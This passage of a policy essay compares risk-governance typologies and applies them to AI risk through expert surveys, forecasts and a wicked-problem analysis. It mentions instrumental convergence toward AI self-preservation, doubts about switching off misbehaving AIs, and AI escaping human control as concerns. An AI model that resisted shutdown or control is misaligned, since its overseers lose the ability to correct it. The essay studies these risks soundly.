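The advice on ambiguous risks is weaker. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* describes Renn and risk scholar Terje Aven's version of the discourse strategy as dialogue that aims to build consensus. IRGC's version is slightly less ambitious, seeking tolerance and mutual understanding with the aim of eventually reconciling people. Neither version explains who decides if people still disagree, so Wesselink and Hoppe's objection to post-normal science applies here too.

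IRGC's own example of ambiguity, genetically modified crops, suggests that such disputes can end in another way. Companies promoted the benefits, but much of the European public doubted them, and people distrusted the evidence that companies submitted. In 2015 the European Union let each member state restrict or prohibit the cultivation of crops that its food safety authority had cleared. This looks more like accommodation than discourse, because governments could keep disagreeing and each act on its own view. It offered a way out of the political dispute because countries can grow different crops, whereas the residents around an incinerator must all live with the same decision.

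### Where the classes fall on the two axes

The IRGC divides the knowledge axis into complexity and uncertainty, which call for different responses from officials. An official can pay for a better model if engineers have the data but haven't worked out how the parts interact. If nobody has the data, a better model won't help much, and she should worry more about whether she can undo a mistake.

But people don't always disagree about difficult matters, and complexity is a kind of difficulty. Hoppe counts the moon landing as a structured problem, even though its dangers would be complex by the IRGC's definition. A complex risk is therefore a structured problem if everyone trusts the experts' account of it, and otherwise a problem with disputed means.

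Conversely, the IRGC classes car accidents as a simple risk, but Hoppe puts traffic safety among the problems with disputed means. The two are probably considering different questions, because an official can require seat belts without knowing which of ten other measures would save the most lives. Even seat belts were disputed when governments made them compulsory. Some drivers objected on grounds of liberty, and John Adams argued that belted drivers would take more risks.

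| Hisschemöller and Hoppe's type | Nearest IRGC class | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | Simple | Also includes complex risks on which people trust the experts |
| Moderately structured, means disputed | Uncertain, or complex if people dispute the causes | Includes camps that are each certain and disagree |
| Moderately structured, ends disputed | Ambiguous (normative) | Shares its class with disputes about evidence |
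| Unstructured | Uncertain and ambiguous | People may not agree that the problem is a risk |

The IRGC scheme classes a risk with settled facts and disputed values as normatively ambiguous. Passive smoking is an example in the 2005 white paper. Suppose everyone in a town accepts that smoke in pubs gives bar staff lung cancer, but they disagree about whether the town council may forbid landlords to allow smoking. Under the scheme, the council should hold a public debate.

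However, the "ambiguous" class groups together different kinds of dispute. A longer experiment might help with the dispute over the rats' livers by showing whether the animals fall ill, but more research on smoke won't settle what a landlord is entitled to do. An official who learns only that a risk is "ambiguous" therefore doesn't know whether to commission a study. Hisschemöller and Hoppe's table is more useful here because it separates conflicts over values alone from conflicts in which the facts are also in doubt.

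IRGC's 2017 wording makes the class of ambiguous risks even wider. It attributes ambiguity to divergent perspectives on a risk, "including the likelihood and severity of potential adverse outcomes". Likelihood is a factual matter, so under this definition the engineers who split between 5% and 95% on the effect of a lower speed limit would make the problem ambiguous, even if they all wanted the same thing.

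The IRGC's interpretative ambiguity fits no cell of Hisschemöller and Hoppe's table. The toxicologists agree about the weight of the livers, and they may also agree that nobody should sell a harmful additive, but they disagree about whether the finding counts as harm. This is close to the dispute over the link between a fact and a norm, which Hoppe described but left out of his typology. An official using his two axes would have to call it a dispute about knowledge or about values, and either label would cover only part of it.

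Many unstructured problems, such as the future of biomass, are both uncertain and ambiguous, but a problem can be unstructured without being uncertain in the IRGC's sense. Two camps with different goals might also be as sure of contradictory factual claims as the divided engineers were, in which case precaution against missing data may be irrelevant.

The other difference is what people disagree about. People who call a risk uncertain and ambiguous have at least agreed to discuss that risk. Some residents near the proposed incinerator instead asked why local industry produced so much waste. Neither an estimate of the risk of a leak nor a debate about whether a leak was tolerable would answer that question.

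### Starting from a risk or from a dispute

The IRGC designed its framework for people who have to assess and manage a risk, while Hisschemöller and Hoppe started from disputes about what the problem is.

The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because the IRGC has officials study opinion before they classify a risk, which the waste agency failed to do. In the first stage, called pre-assessment, officials ask who the stakeholders are and how their views affect the definition of the problem. Scientists then assess the physical risk, while social scientists carry out a "concern assessment" of what people think and fear about it. Officials put the risk in a class only after both assessments.

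IRGC uses North Sea herring to illustrate the value of assessing both a risk and people's concerns about it. Regulators ignored early warnings, and the stock collapsed in 1975. When the warnings returned in 1995, the authorities assessed the stock and the fishing industry's concerns, then quickly imposed quotas. The stock recovered by 2003 without a closure. The concern assessment may have helped fishermen accept the quotas, but the memory of the earlier collapse could have been enough to persuade many of them.

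The next stage sorts risks again, by how willing people are to live with them. A risk is acceptable if nobody needs to reduce it, tolerable if its benefits justify it once it has been reduced, and intolerable if people should avoid it. This sorting creates a difficulty when a risk is normatively ambiguous, because people dispute whether it is tolerable. IRGC lists discourse among its management strategies, but management is for risks that officials have already judged tolerable. IRGC partly avoids this circularity by asking for two-way communication at every stage, but an official who follows the diagram stage by stage could still judge the risk before the debate begins.

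The IRGC also wants different people to be responsible for appraising a risk and for managing it, which should make each group easier to hold to account. Both groups take part in the evaluation between those two stages. Hisschemöller and Hoppe leave the corresponding choice of which problem to work on to politicians, who have to explain it. This makes it clearer to voters who is responsible than the IRGC's shared evaluation does.

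### A phone mast beside a school

A made-up case shows what an official should do under each scheme. A phone company wants to put up a mast 50 metres from a village school, and parents object because of the radiation.

She can settle some of this with arithmetic. Suppose the antenna's signal towards the school is as strong as that of a source sending out 1,000 watts equally in all directions. At 50 metres, the power has spread over a sphere of about 31,400 square metres (4π × 50²), which leaves roughly 0.03 watts per square metre. International guidelines limit public exposure to 4.5 watts per square metre at 900 megahertz, a common frequency for phones, so the school would get less than 1% of the limit.

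The parents reply that the limit itself may be wrong. Since 2011, the World Health Organization's cancer agency has classed this type of radiation as possibly carcinogenic, mainly because of limited evidence about heavy phone users. That evidence is of little use for judging masts, because exposure from them is normally much weaker than from a phone held against the head. Some laboratory studies have also found slight changes in brain activity during sleep after exposure to a phone's signal, but researchers don't know whether these changes affect health.

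| Question about the mast | IRGC class | Hisschemöller and Hoppe's type |
|---|---|---|
| Does it meet the exposure limit? | Simple | Structured |
| Could decades of exposure below the limit cause disease? | Uncertain | Means disputed, if everyone only wants the children to be safe |
| Is a slight change in brain activity a harm? | Ambiguous (interpretative) | No clear cell |
| May a company expose children whose parents object? | Ambiguous (normative) | Ends disputed |
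| Should the mast go up here? | Mostly ambiguous, with some uncertainty | Unstructured |

The 2005 white paper lists weak radiation of this type as an example of interpretative ambiguity. Under the IRGC scheme, the official would commission measurements, a review of the studies, and interviews with the parents about their concerns. If she found the mixture in the last row, she would hold a public discussion that included parents' groups, the company and outside scientists. Because of the uncertainty, she would also look for steps the council could reverse, such as a five-year permit with yearly measurements.

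Hisschemöller and Hoppe would tell the official to find out first whether radiation is the problem. Suppose sixty parents have signed the objection. Twenty are afraid of cancer, twenty-five are angry that nobody asked them, and fifteen don't want to look at a mast. A concern assessment could produce the same numbers, but the next step in that procedure is to judge how dangerous the mast is, which has little to do with the objections of the other forty. With problem structuring, the official could change the question to how the village should choose sites for masts. The company might then offer to use the church tower, which would satisfy some of the forty but possibly none of the twenty who are afraid of cancer.

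If nearly all the parents had been worried about cancer, the IRGC scheme would have been the better guide. Officials who follow it look for trade-offs between risks, and moving the mast to a distant hill involves an important one. A phone transmits more strongly when its signal is weak, so the move could increase the exposure of every pupil who holds a phone to her ear. Parents comparing their views of the problem might miss this unless someone present already knew about it.

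The schemes also differ on beliefs that have no evidence behind them. In 2020, people in Britain set fire to phone masts because they thought their signals spread COVID-19. In Hisschemöller and Hoppe's scheme, the facts can count as contested if enough people hold such a belief. The IRGC's ambiguity class covers only legitimate views, so an official has a reason to answer the belief with evidence rather than treat it as another perspective. The official still has to decide which views are legitimate, and the IRGC's class definitions contain no test for that.

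### Do the classes overlap?

The mast's risk was simple, uncertain or ambiguous, depending on the question. Critics can fairly say that classes with so much overlap don't sort risks. IRGC concedes the overlap, saying a risk is "most often" a combination of classes. *Integrated Environmental Health Impact Assessment for Risk Governance Purposes* likewise describes the framework as dealing with varying degrees of complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity.

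This is a good reply, but it changes the scheme. If the three difficulties are matters of degree, a "simple" risk is one that has little of any of them. Marking each difficulty as high or low gives eight combinations, and the IRGC recommends a strategy for only four. For the other four, it tells officials to choose the level of participation by the risk's dominant characteristic.

That rule can go wrong. Suppose an official scores a risk out of ten and gives it 7 for complexity, 6 for uncertainty and 6 for ambiguity. Because complexity scores highest, she invites outside scientists and leaves out the residents, although the conflict over values is nearly as serious as the technical difficulty. IRGC itself warns against ignoring the mixture and designing too narrow a process for an ambiguous risk, which is better advice than the rule. Most of the strategies can be combined, so she could pay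 for a model, issue a temporary permit and hold a debate about the same risk.

The line between complexity and uncertainty is also hard to draw. If a computer can check 10,000 combinations of failed substations a day, the engineers can check every group of three in about four months, but the nearly 65 million groups of four would take almost eighteen years. For nearly a decade, most of those larger failures will be as unknown to the engineers as the effects of a new organism, even though the grid and the data are the same.

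The IRGC defines risk as uncertainty about, and the severity of, the consequences of an activity or event, so every risk is uncertain, including the simple ones. A separate class of uncertain risks makes sense only if "uncertain" means more narrowly that analysts have little confidence in their own assessment. For example, statisticians can estimate quite well how many drivers will die next year, even though nobody knows which ones, but they could not estimate the effects of releasing a new organism nearly as well.

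Someone also has to recognise the simple risks early, before spending money on studies of opinion. *Conceptualizing social risk in relation to climate change and assisted ecosystem adaptation* applies the four classes to deliberate attempts to help ecosystems adapt. It concludes that all risks except the plainly routine ones need an assessment that considers how people perceive them. But an official may think a risk is routine because she hasn't asked people how they see it. IRGC's answer is to involve stakeholders in pre-assessment, though it warns that an overly inclusive process can end in "paralysis by analysis". A short survey, like the one the Swedish seaweed researchers used to check for opposition, would cost much less than a full concern assessment and would find at least the objections that many people share.

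## How far do people agree on the facts and values of AI risk?

Researchers have surveyed opinion about artificial intelligence thoroughly, and their results give some idea of where AI risk belongs on the knowledge and value axes. But the term "AI risk" covers many problems, and people could easily agree about some and disagree about others. The International AI Safety Report lists threats that range from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of human control, and the MIT AI Risk Repository contains 1,725 documented risks collected from 74 earlier frameworks.

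### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

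For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something such as democracy. The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if companies and governments carried on as before. They also estimated the chances if everyone made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

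| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, as things are | 95% confidence interval | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

Like the ellipses in the South African study, the intervals show how precise the average is, not how much the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. They disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, such as AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend, than about risks with some historical record, such as cybercrime.

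The experts agreed much more about who is exposed to the risks and who should deal with them. Consensus required at least 90% of the answers to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to match it exactly. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this test, compared with only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Across most risks, the experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable, and governments and the developers of general-purpose AI the most responsible.

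These are the views of people who specialise in AI risk, 79% of them from Europe or North America. Some had put themselves forward, and people who worry about AI are probably more likely to do that. The experts also had to imagine for themselves what "practical efforts" would involve, so experts who gave different numbers may have had different policies in mind.

An official who is given a single probability, such as 10%, also can't tell whether the expert had good evidence for it or almost none. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You know that one side has a star and that three others might. If asked how confident you are that a star will come up, you could reasonably say 1/6, because you are sure of only one side. If asked whether a star could come up, you could reasonably say 4/6, which includes the three uncertain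 sides. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk also comes more from ignorance than from chance, and recommends reporting both numbers.

### Disasters of different sizes

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting world events. Its figures on AI disasters look much lower or much higher than those of Saeri and colleagues, depending on which ones you pick. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from May and June 2026.

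| Event | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities cause a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage | 2030 | 21.5% (average expert, Saeri and colleagues) |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median expert, Forecasting Research Institute) |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid (median expert, Forecasting Research Institute) |

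Suppose an AI system carries out a cyberattack in 2029 that costs $120 billion and kills nobody. The attack would count for the first two rows but not for the third, which requires about 800 million deaths. One person could believe all these figures without contradiction, so the difference between 21.5% and 1% doesn't show that the two panels disagree. Showing that would require a question that both panels had answered.

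Members of the institute's panel disagreed with one another. The median member of the public gave the 50-death event a 35% chance, compared with 62% for the experts and 70% for the superforecasters. Forecasters of all kinds thought faster progress was riskier because it leaves less time to adapt. But some doubted that any catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to make governments act first. That disagreement is about politics, so a better understanding of AI systems would not settle it.

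In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The range from 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure a typical expert is, not how far the experts disagree. The question asked when most of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, so an expert who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2040.

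### Why the experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of AI experts about the beliefs behind their views. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and at most about ten were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including these four.

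| Statement | Share who agree | Standard deviation | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.31 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.19 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.32 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 1.13 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

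The experts' answers about the off switch were spread almost as widely as if equal numbers had chosen each of the five options, which would have given a standard deviation of 1.41. They are therefore far from agreeing about something quite basic. Yet more than three quarters thought that researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously, so people can agree that a danger deserves attention while disagreeing about whether it is real.

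Field finds two clusters of belief. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool, and others see future AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. These beliefs are related to how soon experts want AGI, if at all. Those who wanted it soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, and those who wanted nobody ever to build it gave an average of 1.8. Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. For example, 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation.

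His results don't support this well. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. He also gave respondents a short text to read, usually a warning about advanced technology, and it barely changed their minds. Perhaps people who already worry about AI read about instrumental convergence, while others see no reason to.

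More thorough discussion has not produced agreement either. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and that each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. Over the project, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

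Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. All of these are questions of fact, but few can be answered soon. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, and one of the best they found would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average.

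Another difference is harder to place on either axis. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted. If an outcome needs six things to happen, each with a 60% chance given the ones before, its probability is just under 5%. A sceptic could use this calculation to argue that extinction is unlikely. But a reader who commented on the institute's summary pointed out that the worried group saw *survival* as the outcome that needs many things to go right. On that view, the same calculation would make extinction about 95% likely. The two sides could agree on every number and still disagree about which outcome needs many things to happen, a disagreement that isn't about values but that an experiment wouldn't settle.

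In the institute's 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 with known outcomes. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on the long-term risks was close to zero, so an official can't settle the dispute by asking who has been right so far.

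But over the nine months to spring 2026, superforecasters on the institute's current panel raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Their median date for AGI is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. This doesn't necessarily mean they consider a catastrophe more likely, because AI could have an enormous effect without causing one.

### Is the dispute over pace about facts or values?

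People disagree about whether companies should slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. If they disagree only because their forecasts differ, the problem belongs with traffic safety, where people share the same goal. If they would still disagree even with the same forecasts, it belongs among problems with less agreement about values.

Studies of the arguments mostly find that people disagree more about forecasts than about values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses what leading supporters and critics of AI said about existential risk, jobs and human relationships on the Lex Fridman podcast. It classifies their premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral, and concludes that the two sides differ mainly in their causal models and predictions. The 2023 collaboration also supports this view.

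But neither project was likely to find much conflict over values. The institute chose its 22 participants because their estimates of the risk differed, so it had no pairs who agreed on the risk but disagreed about what to do. The podcast's guests mostly build AI or write about it, and they may well share more values with each other than with a translator who has lost all their clients to AI.

The public's answers suggest that its view of AI depends on more than the probability of disaster. In the institute's spring survey, 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over twenty years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. But in the following survey the public thought a major AI accident or attack much less likely than the experts did, so fear of a large disaster can't explain why the public is gloomier. People may care about other things, such as relationships, which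 66.7% of the public and 68.4% of experts expected AI to make worse. Since the two groups agree on this but differ about AI overall, either they weigh relationships differently or the experts expect bigger gains elsewhere. There is some evidence for bigger gains, because 72.7% of experts and only 48.6% of the public thought AI would make people better at solving problems.

Saeri and colleagues also found disagreement over who is responsible, which they consider largely normative. For example, a company may rent out computing power to customers whose AI systems cause harm. Whether it is responsible depends on how far back in the chain of causes one thinks blame should reach. Saeri and colleagues contrast this with disagreement over who is vulnerable, which better evidence could in principle resolve. The experts also differed widely when choosing the three risks that concerned them most. Only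 26.8% chose the most popular risk, weapons and cyberattacks, compared with the 12.5% expected if everyone had chosen at random.

A rough calculation shows when values would matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the extra eight percentage points amount to about 64 million expected deaths. Rapid progress could also save lives. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. If that gap of 1.15 million deaths a year lasted for fifty years, rapid progress would save 57.5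 million lives.

Two people who accept all these numbers could reasonably disagree about slowing down. One might think that losing a tenth of humanity at once is far worse than the same number of deaths spread over decades, because societies would collapse and future generations would suffer. The other might give priority to people who are already ill and could be cured. The experts also expected the rapid path to add ten years to American life expectancy by 2100 without making people much more or less satisfied with their lives, so the choice also depends on whether one values longer lives or happier ones.

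(The totals are only illustrative. A catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity, AI could cure other diseases, and comparing a slow world with a rapid one doesn't tell us what a particular law would do. If one country slowed down and another didn't, the world might get neither the safety nor the cures.)

If slowing down halved the risk, it would remove ten percentage points by the estimate of the worried group from 2023, and 0.06 by that of the sceptics. A sceptic would have to care about preventing the catastrophe roughly 170 times as much as a worried participant to accept the same sacrifice. Few people's values differ by that much, so nearly all the disagreement between these two groups about slowing down would come from their probabilities. Differences in values can matter more among people whose forecasts are close to the panel's median. How much of the public dispute is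 of each kind depends on how many people hold each sort of forecast. Finding out would take a survey that asked the same people about their probabilities, their priorities and their preferred pace. Field asked about beliefs and pace, but hardly at all about what people thought a faster or slower pace was worth.

Disagreements about facts are hard to separate from disagreements about values, because people may believe what suits their camp, as Douglas and Wildavsky argued about older dangers. An engineer who wants to build AGI soon has a motive to think the off switch will work. In the 2023 project, one of the best predictors of whether a participant would change their mind by 2030 was whether their peers did.

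### Four AI issues in the table

AI risk, like roads, is too broad to place usefully in a single cell of the typology. The surveys also used broad categories, so placing narrower issues takes some judgement.

| Issue | Knowledge | Values | Most likely type | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated child abuse material | Mostly settled on the harm, less so on prevention | Agreed | Structured | Prevention may conflict with privacy |
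| Help with biological weapons | Contested | Agreed | Moderately structured, means disputed | The cost to legitimate research |
| AI-only firing decisions | Could be settled by measurement | Contested | Moderately structured, ends disputed | People may agree more than it seems |
| The pace of frontier development | Contested | Contested | Unstructured | Both sides may want the same outcome |

**AI-generated child abuse material.** Hardly anyone defends this material, and it takes no forecast to see that a fake image of a real child harms her. A government can make it illegal to create or share such images and leave enforcement to the police, which Hisschemöller and Hoppe call ruling. The classification is less certain when the question is how to stop the material. Once people can run an image generator on their own computers, its developer can no longer block their requests, and experts may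 differ about what else would work. If a government proposes to scan everybody's private messages, people who agree about the images will disagree about the scanning. The ban is therefore a structured problem, but a law on scanning has disputed ends and possibly disputed means.

Almost everybody wants to keep biological weapons away from terrorists, but people disagree about how much a chatbot adds to what a determined amateur could find in a library and manage in a laboratory. The 21% that experts gave to "weapons and cyberattacks" doesn't settle this, because the category covers everything from lone criminals to states with autonomous weapons. An expert could give it a high figure because of cyberattacks alone.

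People disagree here about the means, and although research can answer that kind of question, the knowledge could stay contested for a long time. Suppose researchers give 80 beginners a harmless laboratory task, and 12 of the 40 with a chatbot succeed, compared with 8 of the 40 without. The difference is ten percentage points, but its standard error is nearly as large, so people on both sides could keep their opinions. By the time a larger trial was finished, companies might have released a better model. Values also matter when developers choose how cautious to be, because a model that refuses every question about viruses is useless to people who develop vaccines.

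**AI-only firing decisions.** Suppose a company's software dismisses warehouse workers without a manager reviewing the case. An audit finds that 3% of its dismissals are mistaken, compared with 5% when managers decided. Someone who wants as few unfair dismissals as possible should prefer the software. Someone who thinks workers are owed an explanation from a person who can be held to account may prefer the managers and accept the extra mistakes. Both can use the audit's findings and still disagree about who or what should make the decisions.

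In practice, the facts may be less settled than in this example, because people can disagree about what counts as a mistaken dismissal, and an audit of one company is weak evidence about another. People may also disagree less about values. If nearly everyone, including employers, wanted a human to make the final decision, the ban would be a structured problem. People would then probably argue about whether a manager who approves 300 dismissals in an afternoon is really making those decisions.

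**The pace of frontier development** is the best candidate for an unstructured problem, because experts disagree about the danger and people with the same forecasts could still want different things. People who all want AI to benefit humanity can disagree about how to compare a cure in 2040 with a risk in 2080, or about who should get the profits. Someone who follows *Why They Disagree* might object that both sides share this goal and dispute only the means, but the goal is too general to settle those questions.

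Governments may act without waiting for agreement. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. The suspension did not count towards the forecast because the models were already out. When Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model voluntarily, some forecasters took the decision as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in, while others thought that companies' restraint made government action unnecessary.

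### Agreed but not done

As climate policy showed, the four cells leave out whether anybody acts on an agreement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its classification. It covers the stages of managing a risk, from planning to mitigation, and sorts the unresolved problems by cause. Some remain open because scientists or engineers have not reached a consensus. In others, AI companies' practices conflict with the established standards for managing risk. The rest are failures of implementation, where people apparently agree on what to do and the practice fits the standards, but organisations do it badly or not at all.

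The difference affects which procedure an official should choose. Suppose every developer of image generators agrees that it should remove known abuse images from its training data, and that the tools for removing them work, but three of ten developers haven't done it. The problem is structured in Hisschemöller and Hoppe's table, but it isn't solved. The official needs inspectors and fines, and would waste money and time on more research or a public dialogue. For biological weapons, by contrast, an inspector would have little to enforce until people agreed on which tests show that a model is too dangerous to release.

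Ziosi and colleagues have no class for disagreement over values, which is a noticeable gap because one of the steps they examine is deciding how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could agree that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident, and one could release it while the other did not. They would not lack scientific consensus, and each might follow its own policy fully. An established standard could settle the matter if it set a limit, but somebody would have had to choose that limit for everyone exposed to the risk.

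The word "apparent" also matters because Ziosi and colleagues state that being listed as an author doesn't necessarily mean endorsing everything in the paper. This is more candid than the American geneticists were about radiation in 1956. A dozen of the paper's authors also co-wrote the Delphi study, most of whose authors had served on its expert panel. An official who cited both papers as independent evidence of expert opinion would count some of the same people twice.

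## Is AI risk a wicked problem?

Of the four AI issues in the last table, only the pace of frontier development looked unstructured. Hoppe would call it wicked, since he treats the two words as equivalent. But several of Rittel and Webber's ten properties can hold even when everyone agrees, as with a dam that nobody can remove. Deciding whether AI risk is wicked therefore requires checking each property, and the result depends a good deal on how the problem is stated.

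### The case that it is

Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, applies all ten properties of a wicked problem to AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across many fields. She mainly criticizes regulators, saying that the European Union's AI Act treats AI as a product with an intended purpose and never mentions AGI. She thinks rules written for products would fail because an AGI would have no fixed purpose and might develop in ways nobody foresaw.

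Some properties of wicked problems fit AI risk well. People explain the danger of AGI in technical, ethical, economic and political terms, and each explanation implies a different remedy. Alignment, which means making AI systems act according to human intentions or values, requires somebody to decide whose values count. Doker cites the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. The preference for saving the young over the old varied greatly by region.

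Other properties fit only because Doker changes their meaning. She takes "no stopping rule" to mean that AGI has no natural end point and might set its own goals. Rittel and Webber meant that a planner can't tell when her work is finished. Phones have no natural end point either, but a regulator can still tell whether a charger is safe. Doker bases the first property partly on scholars' disagreement about what AGI is, but a government could restrict systems that copy themselves onto other computers without deciding whether those systems are generally intelligent.

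Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish normative uncertainty from normative indeterminacy. Under uncertainty, an AI system lacks some information about people's wishes that it could learn. Under indeterminacy, the people concerned have no agreed standard, so there is nothing yet to learn.

Navigation software can learn whether a driver prefers fast or scenic roads by observing her choices for a month. But it may also have to decide how many cars to send through a village to relieve the motorway. Drivers want a short trip and villagers want a quiet street, and observing either group more closely will not show how to weigh one preference against the other.

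Dobbe and colleagues say people often call problems like this wicked. They want developers to give everyone affected a way to object at each stage, from choosing what data the system uses to running it in public. They think developers should keep open the option of not building the system if people still disagree.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) applies the label "wicked problem" to the effects of AI assistants on society as a whole, rather than to a single system. It discusses assistants that act for their users, for example by booking, buying or negotiating. Suppose Rita and Robert want to eat at different restaurants, and Rita's assistant reserves a table at hers before Robert can object. The assistant has served Rita well, but if everyone has one like it, people may trust one another less, and Rita and Robert may not realise why.

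Gabriel and colleagues think that laboratory tests may largely settle whether an assistant is aligned, but that no small experiment can model what millions of assistants will do to a society. They therefore call the beneficial deployment of assistants wicked, without saying the same of alignment. (They add that a wicked problem need not be intractable.)

### The case that it isn't

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten problems that people would need to solve by 2050 for AI to benefit society. The list comes from AI2050, a research programme funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Garfinkel, who wrote the passage on wickedness, says that "suitably realistic and precise versions" of the ten problems are not wicked.

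He first separates facts from values. A problem that is mostly about facts should have a nearly optimal solution once people agree on a formula for scoring the results. City sewers are an example, since engineers know what a good system does and how to build one. Two of the ten problems seem to him to be mostly about facts: overcoming the technical limits of current AI and finding valuable applications for it. Researchers agree on criteria for whether a new method works, and they can test it.

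Garfinkel concedes that problems that directly involve human values are better candidates for wickedness. He names five: aligning AI with human goals, letting everyone participate, deploying AI responsibly, managing its geopolitical effects and governing it. He doesn't discuss the other two in this passage, assuring that systems perform reliably and dealing with economic disruption. He also grants that the question of what it means to be human in the age of AI has no stopping rule.

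So he shows that two of the ten problems, those about making AI more capable and useful, are not wicked. The five he concedes cover much of what people mean by AI risk. Leech and colleagues also say that rejecting the label leaves open the possibility of solving the problems. That may be a good reason to avoid it, but it isn't evidence about whether the problems are wicked.

### The ten properties, tested twice

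"AI risk" can mean at least two problems that differ in how wicked they are. One is keeping advanced AI under human control, so that people can stop or correct it when they choose to. Another is making AI development go well for society.

| Property | Keep advanced AI under human control | Make AI development go well for society |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No definitive formulation | Partly. Somebody must say who should have control, but engineers can then specify what it requires. | Yes. People disagree about what "well" includes. |
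| 2. No stopping rule | Partly. Engineers can finish their work on one model, but the next may need new methods. | Yes. Society can always do better. |
| 3. Solutions are good or bad, not true or false | Mostly no. A system either stopped when its operator told it to or it didn't. | Yes. A translator who lost her job and a patient whom AI helped to cure may judge differently. |
| 4. No immediate or final test | Partly. Engineers can run useful tests, but none is final. | Yes. Some effects will take decades to appear. |
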